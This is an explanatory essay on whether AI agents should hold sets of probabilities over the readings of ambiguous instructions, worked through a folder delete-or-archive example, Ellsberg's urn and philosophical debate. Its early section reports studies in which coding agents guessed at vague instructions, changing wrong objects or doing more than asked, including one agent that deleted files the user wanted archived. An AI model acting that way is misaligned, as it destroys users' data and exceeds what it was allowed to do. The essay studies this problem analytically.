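# Should AI agents represent ambiguous instructions with imprecise probabilities?

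## Unclear instructions, single probabilities and sets of probabilities

Imprecise probability is a family of methods that represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Statisticians, economists and philosophers developed these methods for cases where the evidence seems too thin to fix exact odds. They might also be used in designing AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, move files and send messages. People instruct these agents in ordinary language, which can often be read in more than one way, and the agent still has to decide what to do. It could assign one probability to each reading, or it could keep a set of distributions and choose an action using a decision rule designed for sets. An agent that keeps a set and also prefers known odds to unknown ones may seem likely to check with people more often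 and break fewer things than an agent that uses single probabilities.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested coding agents on 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They wrote each instruction in 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect shared systems. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same. In 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it changed the wrong object, did more than the job required, or both. Only one of the 32 versions was fully explicit, so these figures do not estimate how often everyday requests go wrong. They do show that agents tend to guess when a request is vague and nobody has to confirm each step.

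Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, found something similar in shopping, coding and professional work. Models often did well with a full specification, but when instructions were ambiguous they recovered the user's intended task only 22 to 32% of the time on average. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, includes a case in which an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. That instruction was not ambiguous, but the same loss matters in the example below.

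### One probability for each reading

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clear out the old project folder". The user might want the agent to delete the folder (reading D) or move it into an archive (reading A). A reading is one thing the user might have meant, together with the payoffs that go with it. The payoffs measure how good the result is for the user, and their values here are invented for illustration.

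| Act | User meant delete (D) | User meant archive (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | -100 |
| Archive | 4 | 10 |
| Ask, then do what the user meant | 9 | 9 |

Deleting files that the user wanted to keep is a disaster. Archiving files that the user wanted deleted leaves some clutter but is still worth 4. Asking means requesting clarification, after which the agent still chooses for itself. The answer reveals which reading is correct, so the agent does the right thing and gets 10, minus 1 for the interruption, for a total of 9 under either reading.

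The textbook method for choosing among such acts is to maximize expected utility. The agent multiplies the payoff of an act under each reading by the probability of that reading, and adds up the results. Write p for the probability of D, so that A has probability 1 − p. Then:

- deleting is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100
- archiving is worth 4p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 6p
- asking is worth 9, whatever p is

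An agent is precise if its beliefs are a single probability distribution. A precise agent with p = 0.1 expects 9.4 from archiving, 9 from asking and −89 from deleting, so it archives without asking. An answer would raise its expected payoff from 9.4 to 10, but this gain of 0.6, called the value of information, is less than the 1 that asking subtracts. Asking becomes better than archiving when 10 − 6p falls below 9, which happens when p exceeds 1/6. The agent then asks for any p up to 109/110 (about 0.991) and deletes without asking above that.

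So an ordinary expected-utility maximizer asks over more than four fifths of the range of p. The larger the possible loss, the surer it has to be before it deletes without asking. If a mistaken deletion meant a loss of 20 instead of 100, it would delete without asking once the probability reached about 0.967. But the agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as often when the wording placed the same operation on a shared or production system. Their problem may well be more basic than the choice between single probabilities and sets of probabilities.

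Beliefs also have to change with evidence, and the standard rule is conditionalization. After learning E, the agent's new probability for D is its old probability for D and E together, divided by its old probability for E. Suppose the user typed the instruction just after a low-disk-space warning, and such a warning precedes 60% of requests that mean "delete" and 30% of requests that mean "archive". The agent that started at 0.1 moves to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27), or about 0.18. Because this is just over 1/6, the agent now asks.

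### The assistance game

The example assumes that the agent wants whatever the user wants but does not know what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a formal model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ describing what the human wants. At the start, θ is drawn from a prior distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At each step the players observe the state of the world, act, and see what the other did, so the robot can learn about θ from the human's behaviour. The robot needs no separate incentive to learn θ, because learning it helps the robot earn more of the shared reward.

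Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if the two players can coordinate perfectly beforehand, the robot loses nothing by acting only on the current state and its belief about θ, because that belief already contains everything useful from the history of the interaction. In the folder example, θ is the reading of the instruction, the belief is the number p, and asking the question is another act with its own expected value.

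The belief in these games is a single distribution. That holds for the small games of the early work, which had around ten possible goals or fewer, and for the version in *AssistanceZero* (2025), where the number of possible goals is about 10⁴⁰⁰. It also holds for a recent application to language-model agents. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that keeps a list of things the user might intend, with a weight on each. It asks a question if and only if the expected value of asking, after costs, beats the value of acting now. This is the comparison of 9 with 10 − 6p, carried out by a language model on real sentences. (A weighted list of intents may look like a set of beliefs, but it is still one probability distribution, however long the list gets.)

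The weights in this system come from a language model, which proposes the intents and then scores how well each one fits the conversation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that a trustworthy prior over intents may not be available. They also avoid taking probabilities directly from the model's word predictions, because those often shift with typos and the length of the text. The method still needs a number to start from. The agent in the folder example archives if it starts from 0.1 and asks if it starts from 0.2, and its evidence may not favour either figure.

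### A set of distributions

Suppose the agent has records from two earlier workplaces. In one, 5% of instructions like this meant "delete", and in the other 60% did. The agent does not know which workplace the current user resembles more. It could average the two rates, though whether it should is disputed. Alternatively, it could keep every value of p from 0.05 to 0.6.

Such a set of distributions is called a credal set. Definitions vary a little, but they typically require the set to be closed and convex, as *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) does. This means that the set contains its own boundary and every weighted average of any two distributions in it. With only two readings, a credal set is an interval of values for p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the agent's state of belief to a whole committee, each member of which holds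 one fully definite opinion. An agent with such beliefs is called an imprecise agent.

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability it has anywhere in the set, and the upper probability is the largest. For D these are 0.05 and 0.6, so for A they are 0.4 and 0.95. Lower and upper expectations work the same way, as the smallest and largest expected utility of an act over the set. In the folder example they come out as follows:

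| Act | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | -94.5 | -34 |
| Archive | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| Ask | 9 | 9 |

Deleting at once is the worst of the three acts under every distribution in the set, so the agent can rule it out despite the imprecision. The choice between archiving and asking remains open, because archiving is better when p is below 1/6, asking is better when p is above 1/6, and the set contains values on both sides.

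The agent learns from evidence by conditionalizing each member of the set separately and keeping all the results. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) describes this as applying Bayes' rule to each measure. After the low-disk-space warning, 0.05 becomes about 0.10 and 0.6 becomes 0.75, so the interval's width grows from 0.55 to 0.65. If there had been no warning, updating on its absence would have narrowed the interval to roughly 0.03 to 0.46. Evidence can therefore widen an imprecise agent's spread of probabilities as well as narrow it. A truthful answer to the clarifying question eliminates the spread, because it sends every member to 0 or every member to 1.

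Arbitrarily picking one probability from an interval can determine which option looks best. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) illustrates this with a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails is best if the probability of heads is below 2/5, the third bet is best between 2/5 and 2/3, and the bet on heads is best above 2/3. All three ranges overlap the coin's interval, so any of the bets can come out best, depending on the probability chosen.

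The folder example has the same weakness, but it matters little near the switching point. At p = 0.2, archiving is worth 8.8 and asking 9, so a wrong choice loses only 0.2. The loss grows further from that point. If the right probability was 0.6 and the agent had settled on 0.1, it would archive for an expected 6.4 when asking was worth 9.

### Ellsberg's urn

Nothing so far gives an agent a reason to dislike unknown probabilities as such. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) makes the classic case that people do dislike them, perhaps reasonably. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the axioms as conditions on rational preference. Anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximizing expected utility with a single probability distribution.

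An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one marble, and there are four bets, each paying 1 or nothing.

| Bet | Pays 1 if the marble is |
|---|---|
| I | red |
| II | blue |
| III | red or yellow |
| IV | blue or yellow |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Each choice looks sensible. The probability of winning bet I is exactly 1/3, while the probability of winning bet II could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of winning bet IV is exactly 2/3, while the probability of winning bet III could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

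But no single distribution fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, blue and yellow. An expected-utility maximizer who prefers I to II must have r > b. If the same person prefers IV to III, then b + y > r + y, so b > r, which contradicts the first requirement. Changing the size of the prize does not remove the contradiction, since all four bets offer the same prize.

A credal set can accommodate the pattern. It fixes r at 1/3 and lets b run from 0 to 2/3, with y making up the rest. The lower expectations of the bets are then 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and ranking the bets by these values gives the choices that many people make. The preference for bets with known probabilities over comparable bets with unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. Decision theorists use "ambiguity" for a situation in which the evidence does not fix the probabilities, while in everyday speech it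 is a property of words. It is therefore safer to call the decision theorists' situation "unknown probabilities" and to use "instruction ambiguity" for an instruction that admits more than one reading. An instruction can be ambiguous in this sense even when the agent knows very well how frequent each reading is.

Ellsberg describes the urn choices as deliberate and orderly, made by people who do not expect the worst but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many experiments have reproduced the pattern, but that some later ones found it to be less common than its reputation suggests. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead that people have learned that someone who offers them a bet often has an advantage over them, and that they carry this suspicion over to the urn. On this account, an agent with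 precise probabilities would choose the same way if it thought it might be cheated. That would weaken the analogy with a user's instruction, because a user who writes a vague sentence is not normally trying to win anything from the agent.

The philosopher Katie Steele has pointed out that this defence of the choices works only if the person's beliefs really are unsettled. If the person has a definite probability for blue but cannot introspect it, the two choices still contradict each other. The same is true of a machine that has a definite internal probability but cannot report it.

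### Two questions to keep apart

Applying the urn example to the folder suggests a simple argument for safety. The expected value of archiving depends on a probability that the agent does not know, and the value of asking does not, so an agent averse to unknown probabilities should lean towards asking. With the set of probabilities from 0.05 to 0.6, the lower expectation of archiving is 6.4, while the value of asking is 9. The example suits this argument because it assumes that an answer always arrives, is truthful and settles the matter.

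Even so, the caution depends on the agent's decision rule as well as its credal set. An agent that ranks acts by their lower expectation asks, while an optimistic agent with the same credal set ranks them by their upper expectation and archives, because archiving scores 9.7 and asking scores 9. A precise agent with p = 0.2 also asks, without any credal set or aversion to unknown probabilities. An observer who saw only that an agent had asked therefore could not tell whether its beliefs were precise or imprecise.

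Whether a set or a single distribution better fits the uncertainty in an unclear instruction therefore depends on the agent's evidence. Which decision rule makes an agent safer is a separate question, which depends on how the agent acts: whether it asks before it does something irreversible, and whether it defers, meaning that it proposes an act and lets the human approve or refuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even if no good decision rule for sets existed, this would not show that sets are a faulty model of belief. Conversely, an agent whose credal set accurately represents what it knows about its user could still archive the folder without asking.

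## What kind of uncertainty an unclear instruction creates

An agent can know how common each reading of an ambiguous instruction is, and it can face unknown probabilities even when an instruction is clear. For example, "Restart the server tonight unless that would interrupt the payroll run" has only one reading, but an agent that has never seen this payroll run has little basis for estimating the chance of interrupting it. An argument about unknown probabilities therefore may not apply to ambiguous instructions. How an unclear instruction affects an agent's beliefs depends on why it is unclear and what else the agent knows.

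### Readings with a known frequency

Suppose a company has followed up a thousand requests like "clear out the old project folder" and found that 300 meant "delete" and 700 meant "archive". If a new request comes from the same staff and has no distinguishing features, the agent can use 0.3 as its probability for "delete". Archiving then has an expected value of 8.2 and asking has an expected value of 9, so the agent asks. The sample leaves a margin of error of about three percentage points, but asking is best throughout that range. A credal set would therefore add almost nothing, and an aversion to unknown probabilities would have almost no effect on the agent's choice.

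In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) measure a question's ambiguity using a single probability distribution over its possible readings. They have a language model write several clarifications of the question, group the ones that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and it is zero when one reading has all of it. They can also have the model weight the readings by how likely each one is. For example, someone who asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill probably means the American one, though Canada and Australia have dollars too.

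Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, gives a purer example of this with an invented word, "hails", which is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". The probability that a fair coin will land hails is 0.5 on either meaning, so someone should have a confidence of exactly 0.5 that it will, even though nothing settles what the word refers to.

### Readings with no record

When a new user at an unfamiliar organisation sends the same request, the agent has no such records to consult. It knows that both readings are possible but has little idea how common each one is, just as someone drawing from Ellsberg's urn doesn't know how many of the marbles are blue. If the agent reports that the probability of "delete" is between 0.1 and 0.3, the report could mean two different things.

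*Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (Levi 1985) distinguishes two reasons an agent's probability might be represented by a range. The agent may have a definite probability that nobody, perhaps not even the agent, can identify exactly. Levi calls such a probability imprecise, and the range lists hypotheses about its value. Alternatively, the agent may have no single probability because it regards several distributions as permissible for calculating expected utility. Levi calls this indeterminate and argues that it need not come from confusion or lack of self-knowledge, since someone may see clearly that the evidence does not warrant an exact number.

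Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, gives two examples that differ in whether more time would resolve the uncertainty. Asked to say within five seconds how likely it is that a thousand fair coin tosses will produce 425 heads, most people could only offer something like "less than 1%", but with more time they could work out the answer from a formula. The other example is an urn much like Ellsberg's, where extra time does not help anyone find the probability of drawing a blue ball.

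The terms are easy to mix up because an agent called "imprecise" for having a credal set has beliefs that Levi would call indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "imprecise" for both. ISIPTA's *Isaac Levi* (2019), a retrospective for a conference on imprecise probability, explains the distinction in terms of performance and commitment. Someone who rounds probabilities to a few decimal places performs imperfectly but is still committed to the ordinary rules for exact probabilities. A person with indeterminate beliefs has different commitments, including a different rule for making decisions.

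This matters for an agent built on a language model. Suppose its designers ask the model ten times for the probability of "delete" and get answers from 0.1 to 0.3. If these are noisy reports of a definite 0.2, the designers should collect more answers, average them and have the agent maximize expected utility with the result, which at 0.2 means asking the user. But if the evidence fixes no number, the average is only one of the probabilities the evidence allows, and a thousand more answers would make it more stable but no better supported. The spread of the answers doesn't show which case holds, since a model could answer 0.2 every time and still have no evidence for that figure.

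The two diagnoses also have different consequences for Ellsberg's urn. Steele observed that the popular choices still contradict each other if the person has a definite but hidden probability for blue. Levi explains that an indeterminate probability removes the contradiction because each of the four bets is best within its pair under some permissible distribution, and the person need not use the same distribution for both choices.

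So when the weights of the readings are unknown, a credal set can represent that ignorance, which a single probability leaves out. Lyon assumes that a belief should match the character of the evidence, so imprecise evidence calls for an imprecise belief, but he says he knows of no arguments for or against this principle.

The set also needs bounds, and its width can affect which acts might be best. If the agent knows nothing about the frequencies, the set runs from 0 to 1 and includes probabilities above 109/110, at which deleting without asking is the best act. The narrower set from 0.05 to 0.6 includes no probabilities that high. Few agents are that ignorant, since they can usually look at the folder and at how the user has worked before. But even with a modest set, the agent needs a reason to choose an upper bound of 0.15, which makes archiving best throughout, over 0.2, which leaves the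 choice between archiving and asking open. Lyon compares beliefs to clouds, which have no exact edges, and treats credal sets as imperfect models of beliefs. Using an interval instead of a single number therefore makes the choice less arbitrary, but some arbitrariness remains.

### A word without an exact boundary

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a reader has to choose between separate meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has a fuzzy boundary. In the instruction "delete the old files", the word "old" can be both ambiguous and vague. It could refer to when someone created a file or last opened it, and even after the user settles that, there is no exact point at which a file becomes old.

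Vagueness and ambiguity can look alike formally. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) treats both as conflicts between competing assignments of "true" and "false" to the same sentences. Whether it makes sense to put a probability on each assignment, and so handle "old" in the same way as "clear out", depends on what vagueness is. On the epistemic theory, which *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) attributes to Timothy Williamson, a vague word has an exact cutoff that nobody knows. An agent can then have a probability distribution over cutoffs, and the probability that the file is old is the probability that the cutoff is at or below fourteen months. Either a single distribution or a credal set would fit, depending on the evidence about cutoffs.

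But suppose there is no hidden cutoff. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) points out that asking for an event's probability presupposes that someone has already delineated the event, which a vague word fails to do. Williams offers a way to form beliefs anyway. A "sharpening" is one acceptable way of drawing the line, for example at twelve months or at eighteen. The agent knows the file's age, so on any sharpening it is certain whether the file is old. Its degree of belief is 1 if the line is at twelve months and 0 if the line is at eighteen. Williams represents the agent's attitude by the set of these values, which contains only 0 and 1. Adding the values in between, as the usual definition of a credal set requires, would in his view be "utterly ad hoc".

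Leaving out the values in between can make asking impermissible. Williams considers a rule called Caprice, which permits an act if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. He does not discuss instructions or clarifying questions, but the rule can be applied to the payoffs of the folder example, with "old" in place of "the user meant delete". Deleting is worth 10 if the file is old, archiving is worth 10 if it is not, and asking is worth 9 either way. Asking is not best on either sharpening, so Caprice does not permit it. If the set also contained the values in between, asking would be permissible, since it is best when the probability that the file is old is between 1/6 and about 0.991. Under this rule, then, an agent whose beliefs are spread as far apart as possible can still be forbidden to ask. The result depends on the assumed payoffs, but it reflects a general feature of the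 account, which Williams describes as opposed to compromise.

Williams developed the account for a stranger problem. A selfish man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, will be Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that would make Omega rich. Investing is worth 100 if Omega is Alpha and −100 otherwise, while refusing is worth 10 if Omega is Alpha and −90 otherwise. If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. But if his survival is indeterminate, each act is best on some sharpening, and Caprice permits both. Williams adds that Alpha should choose at random, giving each act a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. The paper builds a model of belief on which such inconstant behavior would be rational, but does not try to prove that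 everyone should behave this way.

For a file-managing agent, this would mean sometimes deleting the fourteen-month-old file and sometimes keeping it, which is hard to recommend when nobody can undo a deletion. The agent would also have to keep its choices consistent, because otherwise Alpha could buy the investment and then sell it back at half price, which loses money on every sharpening. Williams suggests that after each act the agent should set aside the sharpenings on which that act was not permissible. An agent that had deleted a fourteen-month-old file as old would then have to count a twenty-month-old file as old too.

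Other philosophers disagree about what anyone should believe when meaning is indeterminate. In earlier work, Williams argued for "normative silence", the view that knowing a statement is indeterminate places no constraint on one's attitude to it. Bowen's *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences* (2023) defends a more limited freedom, called modest pluralism. The permissible attitudes are those that respect the laws of probability. They include single probability functions, credal sets and, for people whose attitudes are themselves indeterminate, sets of credal sets. On this view, a designer makes no mistake by giving the borderline file a probability of 0.5 or by using a set instead.

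An agent can often avoid the problem by estimating the probability that the user will object to losing the file, rather than the probability that the file is old. Whether the user will object is an ordinary fact about the future, and the agent may have good records of how users reacted to losing files of that age. The vagueness matters more when a rule uses the word itself, such as a company policy that requires staff to delete "old" records. Even then, the agent might be able to predict how the company's auditor would apply the word.

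### A user who has not decided

Sometimes the user asks for a clear-out without having thought about whether anything should be kept. In that case the user meant neither reading, so the probability that "the user meant delete" doesn't describe anything. Asking is also less valuable, because its value of 9 depended on the user having an answer.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a personal essay in "a unique tone" but cannot say which tone. The user recognises it only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. Kim and colleagues built simulated users whose preferences form a tree from general to specific, and who can state only the preferences they have already discovered. When a small Llama model was instructed to help these users discover what they wanted, its score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because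 it mostly asked questions they could not answer. A small Qwen model with the same instructions tended to offer concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. This result is partly built into the simulation, because its rules prevent users from stating undiscovered preferences.

But the simulated preferences exist from the start, even though the users are unaware of them. An agent could sensibly have a probability distribution over the possible trees, or a credal set if it had little evidence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may instead construct their preferences during the conversation. The agent can then only predict what the user will eventually choose, and the prediction depends on what the agent does. The user might settle on archiving with probability 0.8 if the agent suggests it first and 0.5 if the agent suggests deleting. Neither number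 is the probability that the user meant "archive" all along. Replacing the numbers with intervals would not change this, so neither a single distribution nor a credal set over readings represents this kind of uncertainty.

This case may be closer to the vague word than it looks. Williams argues in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* that choosing between values that give conflicting recommendations is a form of choosing under indeterminacy. A user torn between tidiness and keeping a complete record might be in that position. A formal model of such a user would probably start from incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, rather than from the agent's beliefs.

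### Two kinds of uncertainty in language models

Experiments with language models offer some support for treating ignorance of the valid answers as separate from there being several of them. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) call uncertainty first-order when it comes from the question itself, as when a question has more than one correct answer, and second-order otherwise. One of their example questions is which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with England and Wales as separate options. A model might give each option a probability of 0.5 because it has learned that the two countries hosted it together, or because it has no information about cricket. Probability intervals can show the difference, because the model can give narrow ones in the first case and wide ones in the second.

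To measure first-order uncertainty, Yang and colleagues asked the model to price bets that would each pay one dollar if a given answer was correct. They instructed it to consider other reasonable interpretations of the question, and a program repeated the request until the prices added up to one dollar. The score was the entropy of the prices. For second-order uncertainty, they asked the model for a lower and an upper probability for each answer, and the score was 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. For instance, if the lower probabilities were 0.45 each for England and Wales and 0 for the other options, the score would be 0.1. If those for England and Wales were 0.1 each instead, it would be 0.8.

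The first tests used an artificial task so the experimenters could vary the two kinds of uncertainty separately. They gave GPT-5-mini examples of words and their coded versions, and it had to work out the code. The code moved each letter thirteen places along the alphabet and then the last letter to the front, so APPLE became RNCCY. The experimenters also lowercased each letter of the output with a fixed probability. They ignored case when marking, so RNCCY and RnCcY both counted as correct.

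With 80 examples, Yang and colleagues raised the probability of lower case from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. The betting score rose roughly in line with the probability, while the interval score stayed nearly flat. The confidence the model stated when simply asked also reflected the change, so the betting method was not needed to detect it. The researchers then fixed the probability at 0.25 and varied the number of examples. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its interval score fell, but the uncertainty it stated when simply asked remained high.

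The lower-case letters resemble the folder request with a thousand records. The model can estimate their frequency well from eighty examples, and a single distribution can represent the variation. An example of readings with unknown weights is harder to find in these tests. As the model saw more examples, it learned the code and the rate of lower case at the same time, and because the scoring ignored case, only mistakes about the code counted as errors. The tests therefore do not show how the intervals would behave if the model had learned the code but not the rate.

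Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on samples of 200 questions from AmbigQA and MAQA, two collections that mix questions with one correct answer and questions with several. The betting score identified the ambiguous questions better than three other methods, including asking the model directly how likely the question was to be ambiguous. On a version of MAQA with estimates of how often each answer occurs in a large body of text, the betting score correctly identified the more ambiguous of two questions 73% of the time, compared with 66% for a score based on the model's predictive entropy, 52% for one based on generated clarifications, and 50% for guessing.

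The intervals were meant to predict wrong answers. The table compares how well they and the model's ordinary confidence predicted them on the unambiguous questions. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Questions | Model | Intervals | Ordinary confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
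| MAQA | GPT-5 | 0.771 | 0.758 |
| MAQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.730 | 0.689 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-5 | 0.771 | 0.776 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.713 | 0.669 |

The intervals helped with Gemini but made little difference with GPT-5. In the full AmbigQA sample, some questions were ambiguous and the model did not always know the answers. On that sample, the betting score multiplied by an uncertainty score based on sets or intervals predicted errors better than the existing methods.

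These results fit the folder request both with and without records. A single distribution can represent a request that has several valid readings. A set of distributions becomes useful when the agent does not know how much weight each reading deserves, and some evidence suggests that language models can report that kind of ignorance separately.

Yang and colleagues then compared the models' answers on AmbigQA with those that various decision rules would have picked. The models' choices most often matched maximin, which here means choosing the answer with the highest lower probability. They matched less often when the rule was to choose the highest upper probability or the highest single probability. This is weak evidence that the models are averse to unknown probabilities, because a model can match a rule without following it, and the test did not offer a safer option with known odds or a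 chance to ask for clarification.

### From answering questions to taking actions

These experiments tested models that answer questions, which limits what they can show about agents that act. Yang and colleagues define first-order uncertainty as uncertainty the model cannot reduce. This is reasonable for a model that must answer at once, but an agent may be able to resolve an ambiguous instruction by asking one question. An agent that classified ambiguity as irreducible might overlook its best option. The correct answers to an ambiguous question can also all be true together, as with England and Wales, but an agent cannot both delete a folder and keep it, and a user who asks for a clear-out usually wants only one of the possible results.

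Judging ambiguity by looking at answers is also risky. Nahum and colleagues show that gaps in a model's knowledge can distort such estimates in either direction. Such a model may hide a real ambiguity by giving the same answer under every interpretation, or it may answer two wordings of the same question differently, which makes the question look ambiguous when it isn't. They criticize methods that generate an answer for each clarification, but the criticism may also apply to betting prices, since those bets are on answers too. Different interpretations can also correctly lead to the same answer. The tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the top floor or to the tip, and the difference may matter only for a later question. Similarly, two readings of an agent's instructions could call for the same first command but different second ones.

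Nahum and colleagues raised the average score for detecting ambiguity across three collections of questions from 60.85 to 63.34 by working with interpretations alone. Guessing scores 50 on this scale and perfect detection scores 100, so an agent relying on this method would still miss many unclear requests or raise many false alarms.

These tests also count every wrong answer equally, whereas wrongly deleting the folder does far more harm than wrongly archiving it. An interval's width isn't enough to judge the danger of acting, because the same act may be best throughout a wide interval, while a narrow one may lead the agent to delete something valuable. Yang and colleagues note that their method cannot detect ambiguity if the model fails to recognise the alternative answers. An agent that never considers that "clear out" might mean "archive" could report a probability of 1 for "delete",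 with an interval of zero width, and delete the folder without asking.

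## Whether beliefs about the user's meaning should be a set

A set of distributions can express that an agent does not know how much weight each reading deserves. This does not yet show that the agent should use one, since it could also pick a reasonable number and get on with the job. The usual argument against picking a number has three premises:

- An agent's evidence can be too thin to fix a probability for each reading.
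- Any exact number the agent then adopts adds something arbitrary.
- An agent's beliefs should not go further than its evidence.

If all three premises are true, an agent with no record of what a user means by "clear out" should not have a single probability for "delete". Each premise has critics, and sets of probabilities also face objections based on a coin puzzle, measures of accuracy, and how slowly some sets change in response to evidence.

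### Evidence too thin to fix a number

The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is how far it favours one hypothesis over another, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. Suppose one agent has records of a thousand requests, half of which meant "delete", and another has no records and no reason to favour either reading. The evidence is evenly balanced in both cases, so an agent with precise probabilities would probably assign 0.5 to "delete" in each. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, sets of probabilities can distinguish such cases. The first agent's set would contain only 0.5, and the second agent's would contain every value from 0 to 1.

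Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the difference shows up when new evidence arrives. The agent with a thousand records hardly changes its probability after one more request, while the agent with none changes it a lot. The Encyclopedia accepts that this captures the difference in weight, but points out that it cannot explain why someone would rather bet on the well-documented case. The reply therefore works unless thin evidence should affect how an agent acts as well as how it learns.

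A precise agent also needs some way to reach 0.5 without records. The traditional method is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any. But the result depends on how the agent lists the possibilities. "Delete" gets 1/2 if there are two readings, but 1/3 if the agent counts archiving to the office server and archiving to the cloud separately. Chandler makes a similar point about quantities. Spreading probability evenly over how long ice stays in a cloud does not spread it evenly over how fast the ice falls, although the two describe much the same thing. Jon Williamson, who defends a version of the principle, answers that the choice of language already reflects some of our evidence.

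That answer is less convincing where there is no natural list of alternatives to start from. Adam Elga, who uses a betting argument to defend precise probabilities, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, or even what the alternatives are.

Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise probability, and that people may fail to reach it only because their computing power is limited. The Encyclopedia replies that this explains some imprecise beliefs but does not rule out evidence that supports no precise probability. The missing records seem to be such a case, since more computing time would not supply them. Still, a language model has learned from many written requests to tidy things up, so it has much better evidence about what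 "clear out" means than anyone has about the bag. The premise is plausible for some instructions, but an agent is not necessarily completely ignorant of what a new user means.

### Whether a set is less arbitrary

Mark Kaplan objects to a number that someone gives only because they have to give one. Naming 0.8 under that pressure doesn't show that the person had a reason to choose it. Kaplan calls the demand for a number "false precision".

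But the bounds of a set are partly arbitrary too. A set of sets could express doubt about the bounds, but those sets would also need bounds. Williamson argues that we should avoid this regress by using a single probability from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical answer is to make the model only as complicated as the task requires. For example, we need to include the moon's gravity when predicting the tides, but we can ignore it when calculating a cannonball's path.

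A defender of sets could add that having to make some arbitrary choices is no reason to make more of them. This seems right about belief, but it helps less with action, because the act still depends on a number that the evidence does not settle. If the agent in the folder example ranks acts by their lower expectations, it switches from archiving to asking when its upper bound for "delete" passes 1/6, just as it would if it had a single probability that passed 1/6.

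### Probabilities about probabilities

A precise agent can also represent limited evidence with a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. Suppose the agent thinks the true rate of "delete" among this user's requests is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.6. It averages the possible rates to get a probability of 0.325 that the present request means "delete". Archiving is then worth 10 − 6 × 0.325, or 8.05, and asking is worth 9, so the agent asks. It would do the same if it knew the rate was exactly 0.325.

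The two agents respond differently to new evidence. If an earlier request from the same user turns out to have meant "delete", the agent with the second-order distribution raises its probability from 0.325 to about 0.40, because high rates have become more likely. The agent that knows the rate stays at 0.325. A precise agent can therefore represent how much it has yet to learn, which makes the complaint that a single probability hides a lack of evidence much weaker.

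But the even spread is a choice. The agent could instead have spread its confidence evenly over the odds of "delete", from 1:19 to 3:2. The average probability would then be about 0.40 before it learned anything. Both figures lead the agent to ask here, but with other payoffs they might not.

A second-order distribution that the agent averages before acting cannot produce the caution seen in the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn, because averaging makes the agent an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the agent could use the distribution in some other way that allows those choices, but that this would depart from the standard theory as much as a credal set does. This counts against averaging only if an aversion to unknown probabilities is worth having, which *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* disputes. If it isn't, a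 second-order distribution may give a designer most of what a set was meant to provide.

### Suspending judgement

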